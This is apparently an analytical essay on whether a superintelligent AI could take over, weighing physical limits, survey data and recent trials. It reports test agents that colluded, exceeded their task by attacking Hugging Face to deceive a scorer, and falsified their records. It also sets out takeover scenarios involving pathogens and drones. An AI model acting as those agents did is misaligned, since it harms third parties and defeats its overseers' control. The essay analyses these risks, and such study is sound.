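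Alexander replies that he doesn't need anything so precise. GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, he expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6, and he sees no good reason to put the ceiling just below human ability. He also cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. The factor is one number for each model, chosen to account for as much of the difference between models as possible. Models that are good at programming tend to be good at grammar and trivia too, much as people who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the rest. Alexander adds that psychologists have found a similar pattern in rats and primates.

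The 80% figure is good evidence that AI abilities are related, but weaker evidence about superintelligence. Existing models differ largely in how much data and computing power went into them, and more of both would raise most scores together even if the underlying skills had little in common. We also can't infer from the factor how high any score could go, or how well a model would do at something no benchmark tests, such as running a secret laboratory.

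Alexander compares Pinker's argument to a joke paper from 2017, which "proved" that machines can't be larger than humans because size has many dimensions. A cruise ship is larger than a person by any measure. That is fair, but a system that is superior overall can still have weaknesses. For example, in 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat one of the strongest Go programs in 14 of 15 games, using a strategy that another program had found by searching for weaknesses.

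Alexander accepts that today's models are uneven, but expects even their worst skills to exceed human level as they improve. If he is right, an AI could still surpass people at most things long before it surpasses them at everything. It could become able to take over at some point in between, depending on which skills came last.

### Thinking and finding out

Pinker also argues that a mind can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Yudkowsky has imagined one that needs very little of either. In a 2008 essay he claimed that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. But at the Earth's surface, Einstein's theory of gravity differs from Newton's by about one part in a billion, which is far too small a difference for a webcam to record. The superintelligence might think of relativity,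 but it couldn't tell it from countless other theories that fit those frames.

Einstein's work partly supports Yudkowsky. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory, without making any new observations. Nobody knows how much unused evidence of this kind the scientific literature contains, so an AI might make a burst of discoveries before it needed a laboratory.

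Mathematics needs no laboratory. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Their proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Claude has since shortened it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Such success is a poor guide to biology, where no program can confirm that a new drug works as intended.

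*AGI Ruin* cites AlphaZero, a program that became better than any human at Go by playing against itself. A computer can simulate Go exactly, so AlphaZero could play far more games than a person could in a lifetime. Nobody can simulate a human body or a government exactly, and an AI that practised on a rough simulation might learn the simulation's errors.

Intelligence can still shorten experimental work. Suppose a project needs ten rounds of experiments, each with a month of thinking and two months of waiting, for a total of 30 months. Instant thinking would cut that to 20 months, and if better ideas also halved the number of rounds, the project would take 10. Running experiments side by side could save more time, but it can't speed up an effect that takes a year to appear. The need for experiments is therefore a strong objection to the claim that an AI could develop a new weapon within days,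 but a much weaker objection to the claim that it could do so within a few years.

### Chaos

The weather is chaotic, which means tiny errors in measuring its present state grow until they ruin the forecast. If the errors double every two days, they grow 1,024-fold in 20 days, so measurements a thousand times as accurate would keep the forecast useful for only about 20 days longer. Measurements a million times as accurate would add about 40 days.

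In the real atmosphere the gain is smaller, because small errors grow faster than large ones. A mistake about a single cloud can double within hours. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in 1969 that this may limit how far ahead anyone can forecast, however much measurements improve. In a model like his, each halving of the size of the smallest feature forecasters can measure adds only about 63% as much forecast time as the previous halving. If the first halving adds five days, any number of halvings adds less than 14 days in total.

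No amount of intelligence removes this limit on forecasting. Politics has no equations as good as those for the weather, and people change their behaviour when they hear a forecast. So probably no AI could carry out a takeover plan that depends on predicting a particular official's decision three years ahead. But a planner can watch events and adjust, as sailors did when they crossed oceans long before anyone could forecast the weather for the whole voyage.

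Chaotic systems are unpredictable for humans too, but this still reduces a more capable AI's advantage, because skill matters less when an outcome depends more on luck. Suppose an AI has a 55% chance of winning any one encounter with its human opponents. That makes it only a slight favourite in a single encounter, but over 101 independent encounters it has about an 84% chance of winning the majority. Unpredictability is therefore a greater obstacle to a takeover that must succeed at the first attempt than to an AI that slowly gathers money and influence and can survive some losses.

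### Hard problems and perfect play

Some critics doubt that superintelligence is possible. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, writes that nobody knows how to build one or even whether anyone could. A reader commenting on his essay goes further, arguing from mathematical logic that no machine could outdo people at everything and never make a mistake. The commenter relies on two proofs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Kurt Gödel had already proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove.

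This rules out a perfect machine, but a machine could be dangerous without being perfect. The commenter accepts that a machine might make fewer mistakes than people in most fields, but wouldn't call it superintelligent. People can't solve Turing's problem in every case either, and they can still write computer viruses.

Other problems have solutions that take too long to find. A driver who wants the shortest round trip through 20 towns has about 60 million billion routes to choose from. With every known method that always finds the shortest route, the time needed grows explosively as the number of towns increases. Most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this growth, in which case a superintelligence couldn't find one that does.

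But that claim is about the worst case. Programs have found the provably shortest route through more than 80,000 real locations, and on much larger maps they come within a fraction of 1% of the shortest, which is close enough for a delivery company. Predicting a protein's shape is also extremely hard in the worst case, at least in simplified models. AlphaFold 2 still does it well for most natural proteins, partly because evolution favours proteins that fold reliably.

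Worst-case hardness offers little protection unless ordinary cases are hard too, so cryptographers try to choose problems that are hard in almost every case. They rely on the fact that nobody has found a fast way to solve these problems, since there is no proof that none exists. In *AI #197*, Zvi reports that American security agencies and companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have urged a rapid move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, after cryptographic advances whose details were still unclear. An attacker can also bypass the mathematics by stealing a password.

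Some naturally occurring problems in chemistry are hard to compute. A full description of 300 interacting particles with two states each takes 2^300 numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations, which work well for many molecules and badly for others. An AI could find better approximations, but it would probably still have to make and test the difficult molecules.

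A limit on how well a game can be played protects people from a smarter opponent only if they already play close to that limit. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no superintelligence could then beat that child. Researchers proved in 2007 that draughts is also a draw if both sides play perfectly. The best chess programs draw most of their games against one another, but they easily beat every human because the limit in chess is far above human skill.

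The commentator Richard Hanania has argued more generally that intelligence has diminishing returns. He also suspects that quarrels over IQ have led people to picture all species and machines on a single scale of intelligence. Altman's logarithm also implies a kind of diminishing returns, but he claims that the economic value of each further step in intelligence rises fast enough to make up for them.

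The benefit of extra intelligence probably varies by task. It doesn't help in guessing a coin toss, but it may help enormously in finding a flaw in a million lines of code. For Yudkowsky's argument, the benefit matters most in hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy, and it would be surprising if humans were close to the limit of what is possible in all four.

### Brains and the limits of physics

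Yudkowsky has claimed that the human brain is about a million times less efficient than it could be. The engineer Jacob Cannell disputed this in 2023. If Cannell is right, it would be much harder for an AI to become vastly more intelligent on its existing hardware.

Cannell's argument starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information. At body temperature this is about 0.02 electronvolts. Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10^14 operations a second at its synapses, the connections between neurons, on roughly 10 watts. That comes to about 600,000 electronvolts per operation, so a millionfold improvement in energy efficiency would leave 0.6 electronvolts per operation.

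This figure, 0.6 electronvolts, is still about 30 times Landauer's limit for one bit. But an operation at a synapse amounts to reading a stored value, doing a small calculation and storing the result. That involves several bits, and each step has to be reliable. Cannell concludes that 0.6 electronvolts is too little for any ordinary computer. A reversible computer could in theory avoid the limit by not erasing information, but he expects that such a machine would have to be enormous, use exotic materials or do extensive error correction.

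He also doubts that better software would produce a sudden leap. Evolution and AI researchers have searched separately for ways to build a mind, and he thinks they found much the same solutions. He compares the limits of software to those in video games, where even the cleverest programmer couldn't make a modern game run on an old Atari console. He considers foom possible but unlikely.

Cannell then supposes that an AI takes over every high-end AI chip in the world, which he put at under a million. A million chips could do about 10^21 calculations a second. If training a human-level AI takes 10^26 calculations and the next level takes ten times as many, the AI would need about 12 days to train one successor. If human level takes only 10^24, several rounds would fit into a week. The limit also depends heavily on the date, since at the 3.3-fold yearly growth in computing capacity mentioned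 earlier, three years would cut the 12 days to about eight hours. Cannell replies that people's AI-assisted abilities grow along with the supply of chips, so an AI also has more to overcome.

His energy argument has a larger gap, because a limit on thinking per watt doesn't limit the number of watts. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as ten million brains. If its chips did only a thousandth as much useful thinking per watt as brains do, it would match 10,000 people who never slept and could copy what they learned to one another.

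Scientists also differ enormously in what they discover, although their brains use about the same amount of energy. A brain can therefore be close to the physical limit for computation but far from the limit for useful ideas. Chimpanzee brains are presumably about as energy-efficient as ours, yet chimpanzees cannot compete with us.

### The dispute over nanomachines

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson sums up Yudkowsky's scenario as self-replicating nanobots that turn everyone to goo, and explains why he is not fully convinced. In Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, the AI orders proteins by email, and these assemble into tiny machines that build tougher ones from diamond-like material. The tougher machines copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at once.

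The engineer Eric Drexler made molecular assemblers famous with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He proposed that these machines would build objects by guiding reactive molecules into exactly the right positions. In 2001 the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected that an assembler would need "fingers" to control all the atoms around a reaction. He argued that the fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of the atoms.

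Drexler answered that his assemblers didn't need fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, which make proteins in cells, position molecules without them, and every living cell shows that molecular machines can copy themselves. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon. Assemblers that worked like enzymes would share these limits, and Drexler would still have to explain the chemistry of any other kind.

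Both had a point. Cells prove that self-replicating molecular machines are possible, but only soft ones that work in water. Drexler's detailed designs for hard machines mostly assumed a vacuum, because in air or blood the reactive tips that place the atoms would quickly react with the wrong molecules.

The blogger titotal reviewed the research in 2023 and found a small field made up mostly of computer simulations. Experimenters had moved individual silicon atoms with the tip of a microscope, but nobody had built a working part of a diamond machine. To get from there to a self-replicating robot, an AI would have to solve many problems for which there was almost no data. It couldn't reliably solve them by simulation either, because small errors in the approximation can matter most for reactions of this kind.

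A microscopic robot that lives off air and sunlight would also have to use roughly the same elements and energy as bacteria. Defenders of nanotechnology can answer that engineers aren't bound by the limits of evolution, since aeroplanes outperform birds. But aeroplanes are built in factories and rely on metals and fuels that no bird could produce inside its body. A self-replicating robot would have to carry its factory with it. Cannell thinks cells are already about as good as such robots can get.

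These objections make it very unlikely that an AI could design diamond nanomachines from theory alone and have them work the first time, though they don't prove that such machines are impossible. They are also less reassuring than they seem, because an AI limited to biology could still use diseases as weapons.

### Strong enough to win

The main reply to all these limits is that an AI only has to be better than its human opponents, not omnipotent, and that those opponents face the same limits. Chess programs, for example, beat humans without playing perfectly.

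The reply is right that disproving godlike AI doesn't disprove the danger. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his letter. But the chess comparison assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. Humanity starts with the armies, factories and power stations, and can use its own AIs. A better player can lose after giving away enough pieces, and nobody knows how many pieces humanity's head start is worth.

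Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, opens with a takeover from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander wrote with the AI Futures Project. The takeover needs no miracles of physics. The AI first cures most diseases and ends poverty, while people come to believe that the alignment problem is solved. For about three months it covers the land around them with factories and solar panels. Then it releases a dozen quietly spreading pathogens, activates them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

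The story avoids several of the limits by giving the AI laboratories for experiments and robots to keep the electricity on after people are gone. But the AI still has to release the pathogens without a full rehearsal, and its plan works only if almost everyone catches them before anyone notices.

A long plan is fragile if every step must succeed. If a plan has 20 independent steps and each has a 90% chance of working, the whole plan has a 12% chance. At 99% per step, it has an 82% chance. An AI could improve its odds by retrying failed steps, but only if the failures didn't alert anyone.

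Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They wrote that such threats "cannot be ruled out" but that anyone attempting extinction would have to overcome significant constraints, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, calls extinction forecasts prophecies because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. His criticism also applies to confident claims that AI won't cause extinction, which nobody can test either. Extinction is also much harder to achieve than takeover, since an AI could remove people from power while millions of them survived in remote places.

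The table shows how much of each scenario is left once the limits apply.

| Scenario | Main limit | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond nanomachines kill everyone within weeks | Untested chemistry and slow experiments | Very little, unless the AI has years and laboratories |
| A secret plan foresees human decisions years ahead | Chaos | A looser plan that the AI revises as it goes |
| An AI breaks all encryption by thought alone | Computational hardness, if cryptographers' assumptions hold | Attacks on faulty software and careless people |
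| Engineered diseases, then drones | Experiments, and a release that has to work the first time | A real danger from an AI that already has laboratories and factories |
| Thousands of AIs run much of the economy, then turn on people | None of these | The whole scenario, if the AIs' goals are bad and people don't notice |

These limits count most against the fastest scenarios, in which an AI with only an internet connection destroys humanity before anyone can react. They barely affect the slowest scenarios, in which people give an AI control of laboratories, factories and weapons because it has been so useful. A slower takeover gives people more time to discover what the AI is planning, but it also gives the AI more time to earn their trust.

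## What trials and incidents show about AI's power in the world

No AI has come close to taking over the world, but researchers have measured how well current systems do some of the things a takeover would require. They have compared AI with skilled persuaders, given it to beginners in a biology laboratory, and tested it on unsolved mathematics and a simulated computer network. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents attacked a real company during a test.

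### Persuasion

An AI without a body needs people to act for it, at least at first, and Yudkowsky expects it to pay or manipulate them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, on how well AI can change people's minds. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a partner who was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI.

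The table gives the average shift in opinion, compared with people who had chatted with an AI about something unpolitical.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Received the topics a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
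| 43 of these debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, practising against the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to rely on information | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best performers could win £1,000. AI's lead over the elite debaters was slightly larger than the debaters' lead over members of the public. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

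The AI's lead seems to come from writing faster and at greater length. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restricted AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

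In the fourth experiment, AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21p, and the fundraisers raised it by 7p.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

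This is good evidence that AI persuades people better than skilled strangers do in a short text conversation. It is much weaker evidence that an AI could talk people into helping it against their own interests, since the participants had volunteered to chat and were asked for only a spare pound. The effect faded, but this is only partly reassuring because an AI can talk to the same person every day and to millions of people at once. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

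### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people with almost no laboratory experience learn the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Of the 153 participants, 76 could use the internet but no AI, and 77 could also use the leading AI models of the time, with the safety filters off.

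Four of the people with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) completed the three main tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but anything from a slight disadvantage to a 2.6-fold benefit was plausible.

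People with AI got further through the tasks than those without it, though few of them finished. Of those with AI, 69% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and they did so about six days sooner.

These results are evidence against the claim that the AI of mid-2025 could easily enable a beginner to make a virus. A real attempt would also be harder than the trial, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and tested each skill separately. But the trial has little bearing on what a far more capable AI could do with trained biologists or robots, which is what Yudkowsky fears. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case.

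### Unsolved mathematics

Mathematics has produced the most striking results. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) selects 68 of the conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. All were open in August 2026, and a solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. An AI has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, so that a computer can check the answer. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. By 29 October, people and AIs had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

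By 6 October OpenAI had published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The model therefore failed on most of the problems, or at least produced nothing on them that OpenAI thought worth publishing.

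Checking has been slower than publication. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others (Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model couldn't solve.

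Even a computer-checked proof can leave doubt about what it proves. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, as both a paper and a computer-checked proof written in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean proof solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

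So mathematicians have confirmed fewer than the total of 722, but even a few dozen correct solutions to old problems would be far beyond what AI could do a year or two earlier. They are evidence that AI can have original ideas, at least where it can check an idea by reasoning alone.

### Breaking into computers

Hacking is a more direct route to power, because an AI could use it to obtain money, secrets and computers to run on. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published results from a simulated attack on a company's network. Taking over the whole network required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps per attempt. But the simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the test did not penalize the model for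 setting off alarms.

Three months later, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to use a particular flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet.

Some of the agents' tasks were accidentally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had been given these tasks. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

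METR concluded that the hundreds of agents that attacked another company mainly wanted to know how the automatic scorer worked. Early accounts, including Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026), had supposed that they wanted the answers to the test. Within hours of making contact, the agents had already found a way to produce the flag for any of their tasks. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it, so they attacked the company to look for a way to deceive the scorer. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built such a check.

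The agents were well organized. One assigned work to hundreds of others, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the rest. Many recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway. The agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it examined.

The attack wound down on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended. METR couldn't tell why so many stopped at about the same time. Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible. In August OpenAI published a 37-page report on how the models had hacked out of the test environment, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

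METR's account has some gaps. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to use AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI could remove confidential details, though METR says it removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The investigation also did not cover a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

### A failed test or a warning

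Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, thinks the public has badly misunderstood the incident. He told Yascha Mounk that OpenAI had reasonably switched off the models' safety controls for a test, but had negligently failed to contain them. In his view, the supposed army of a thousand AIs was one program running many times in parallel. He thinks AI can do a lot of damage but considers extinction by AI about as worrying as an alien invasion.

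Other critics also object to talk of rogue machines. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering would have prevented the attack. She thinks OpenAI benefits from the idea that its models act on their own, because that idea excuses the company and makes the models look powerful. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that the AI had cheated to do what it was asked.

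They are right that OpenAI was responsible. But a company's negligence doesn't make the agents' behaviour harmless, since companies will probably be negligent again. Kaplan's point about a single program is also less comforting than he suggests. OpenAI was running several models, and copies of one model might cooperate more easily than different models would.

In an essay for Persuasion, Kaplan rejects the idea that AIs will spontaneously develop goals of their own. The incident fits that view, because the agents were only trying to pass a test. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require spontaneous goals. He claims that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to do things its makers would forbid, as the goal of passing a test did here.

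Writing for Planned Obsolescence, one of METR's investigators reached the opposite conclusion to Kaplan, calling the incident "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one we will get. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* links such incidents to the danger that people could permanently lose power to AI, perhaps within ten years.

I think the incident is strong evidence about how AI agents may behave and weak evidence about how powerful they are. Hundreds of them worked together against their developer's restrictions although nobody had told them to cooperate, so developers can no longer assume that separate agents will stay separate. But breaking into one company is far from defeating humanity, and even 80,000 Hours accepts that there has been no significant damage so far. The attack also faded when the agents' runs ended, which suggests that most of them still depended on the computers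 OpenAI had given them.

The agents' mistake about the scorer shows poor judgement, but it may also have made them easier to catch. If they had known that nobody was checking, they could have handed in their flags and left Hugging Face alone.

Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that people would waste warnings like this. The early response was mixed. It included questions from Congress, an industry pledge, disclosures by two other AI companies and a bill, not yet law, to ban superintelligence.

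### Where AI does best

AI seems to do best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and hacking, and worst where people have to handle materials and wait for cells to grow. A plausible reason is that developers can train a model on huge numbers of problems if a program can check the answers, while checking a single answer in a laboratory might take weeks.

Persuasion doesn't fit this pattern, because AI beat the experts even though no program can check whether an argument will convince a particular person. Like mathematics and hacking, persuasion can be done entirely by producing text, which AI does very quickly. Speed and volume explain most of AI's lead in the persuasion trial and probably help in the other two fields as well.

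The biology trial is also mixed evidence. Participants got useful instructions from AI for growing cells, which takes careful handwork. They had more trouble assembling DNA, partly because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. So at least some of the failures came from bad advice rather than poor manual skill, and better models could give better advice.

The comparison between fields is also unfair to biology, because the trial used models about a year older than those behind the recent results in mathematics. It also measured how much AI helps a beginner, while the mathematical tests measure what AI can do by itself. But the models' age explains only part of the gap, because experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, while the beginners were still in the laboratory.

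On balance, the evidence supports a looser version of the pattern, in which AI has the largest effects where it can do the whole job through a computer. This fits the theoretical point that experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. It also means an AI's weakness in the physical world would matter less if it could persuade or pay people to do physical work, or hack machines that do it.

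None of these results sets an upper limit on what later systems could do. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the Erdős problems in a test that Epoch published on 1 September, and within five weeks further solutions from OpenAI showed that this was not the limit of AI's ability. The comparison doesn't measure progress, because the later solutions came from a different model and OpenAI was not bound by the test's $300 budget, but an AI attempting a takeover would not be bound by such a budget either.

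Researchers would need to run a new trial to find out how much current models help in a laboratory, which would take time. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their trial ended, when the models they had tested were already out of date. If progress continues at this pace, evidence about laboratory work will usually be older than evidence about mathematics or hacking, and sceptics who rely on it will be describing models that companies have already replaced.

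## Surveys, forecasts and track records

Researchers and forecasters have estimated how likely AI is to improve itself explosively or kill everyone, although no experiment or model can yet determine these probabilities. Some of their shorter-term predictions can now be checked.

### What AI researchers expect of an explosion

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the first three rounds. In each, some respondents read an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument an "about even chance" (41–60%) of being broadly correct in all three years. In 2023, 299 of the 2,778 respondents rated it.

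AI Impacts also asked what would follow "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| After high-level machine intelligence | Median probability in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically within 2 years | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years | 10% |
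| The same within 30 years | 60% |

The 10% figure comes closest to a forecast of foom, though none of these figures is one. It suggests that the typical researcher thinks a quick leap to superintelligence is possible but unlikely. It may still understate the chance of an intelligence explosion. AI would probably take over AI research before it could do every human job, so an explosion could be well under way before the two years began.

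Respondents also thought AI progress over the previous decade would have slowed most if computing costs had fallen half as far, and least if researchers had put in half the effort or algorithms had improved half as much. If they're right, compute could be a bottleneck, and millions of AI systems doing research without extra chips might speed up progress less than enthusiasts hope. But so many people answered exactly 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

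Later polls are smaller and show no more agreement. The 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion is possible. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 26% of the 103 researchers whom the publication Cybernews polled in October 2026 said that AI can already improve itself recursively, and another 35% expected this to take between three and 25 years. The respondents probably define recursive self-improvement differently, since they disagree about whether it already exists.

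Forecasts also depend on who makes them. In August 2025 a group of experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) gave an 8–20% chance that effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Nine months later Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could build its own successor without help. Cunningham and colleagues cite both forecasts as evidence for acceleration, but the two predict different things, since an AI could build its successor by itself and still have to wait for the same chips.

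The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, is bolder still. Its November 2026 update, listed in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The possibility has also become respectable. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural networks, and OpenAI's chief scientist are co-authors of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper is about what would happen in that case, so co-authoring it doesn't imply a prediction that it will happen.

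### What they say about extinction

In 2023 AI Impacts asked survey respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16%. By December 2024 the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the latest survey. For that survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses. It didn't publish the results until September 2026.

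The 10% figure is not an estimate of extinction alone, because someone who expects AI to take control and leave everyone alive could give the same answer as someone who expects it to kill everyone. The answers also vary widely. In Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the December 2024 answers run from 1% at the lower quartile to 25% at the upper, and Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

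Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,321 people how likely AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. It asked a separate group of 661 only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. That can't be more likely than AI causing such an outcome in any way at all, but this group's median was 10%. The 2022 survey had the same inconsistency. Similarly, in the 2024 survey, machines were forecast to have an even chance of doing every task by 2042, but every occupation only by 2098.

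Grace and colleagues describe an even larger effect in a related study. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how researchers asked, and were far lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that asking about extinction at all encourages people to take it seriously. That may be true, but we can't infer from it whether 5% is too high.

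The surveys also seem to include too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. Some of these researchers are much more worried than the median respondent. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance to a coin toss in a series of interviews that SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes. The interviewers admit that their sample has too many members of safety teams. People often join those teams because they already think AI is dangerous, so their opinions can't represent those of everyone at the companies.

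Probability estimates for smaller disasters are much higher. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. But a financial loss of over $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and a single bad hurricane can cause a loss that large.

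Even professional forecasters can misreport what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts, published a figure of 23% for a "rapid" scenario by 2030. But it had asked what share of the panel would later say that this scenario matched events best. The institute corrected its wording after readers complained, according to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. The two questions can have different answers, since everyone on a panel could expect 23% of their colleagues to choose a scenario without giving it a 23% chance themselves.

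### Eight weeks of argument

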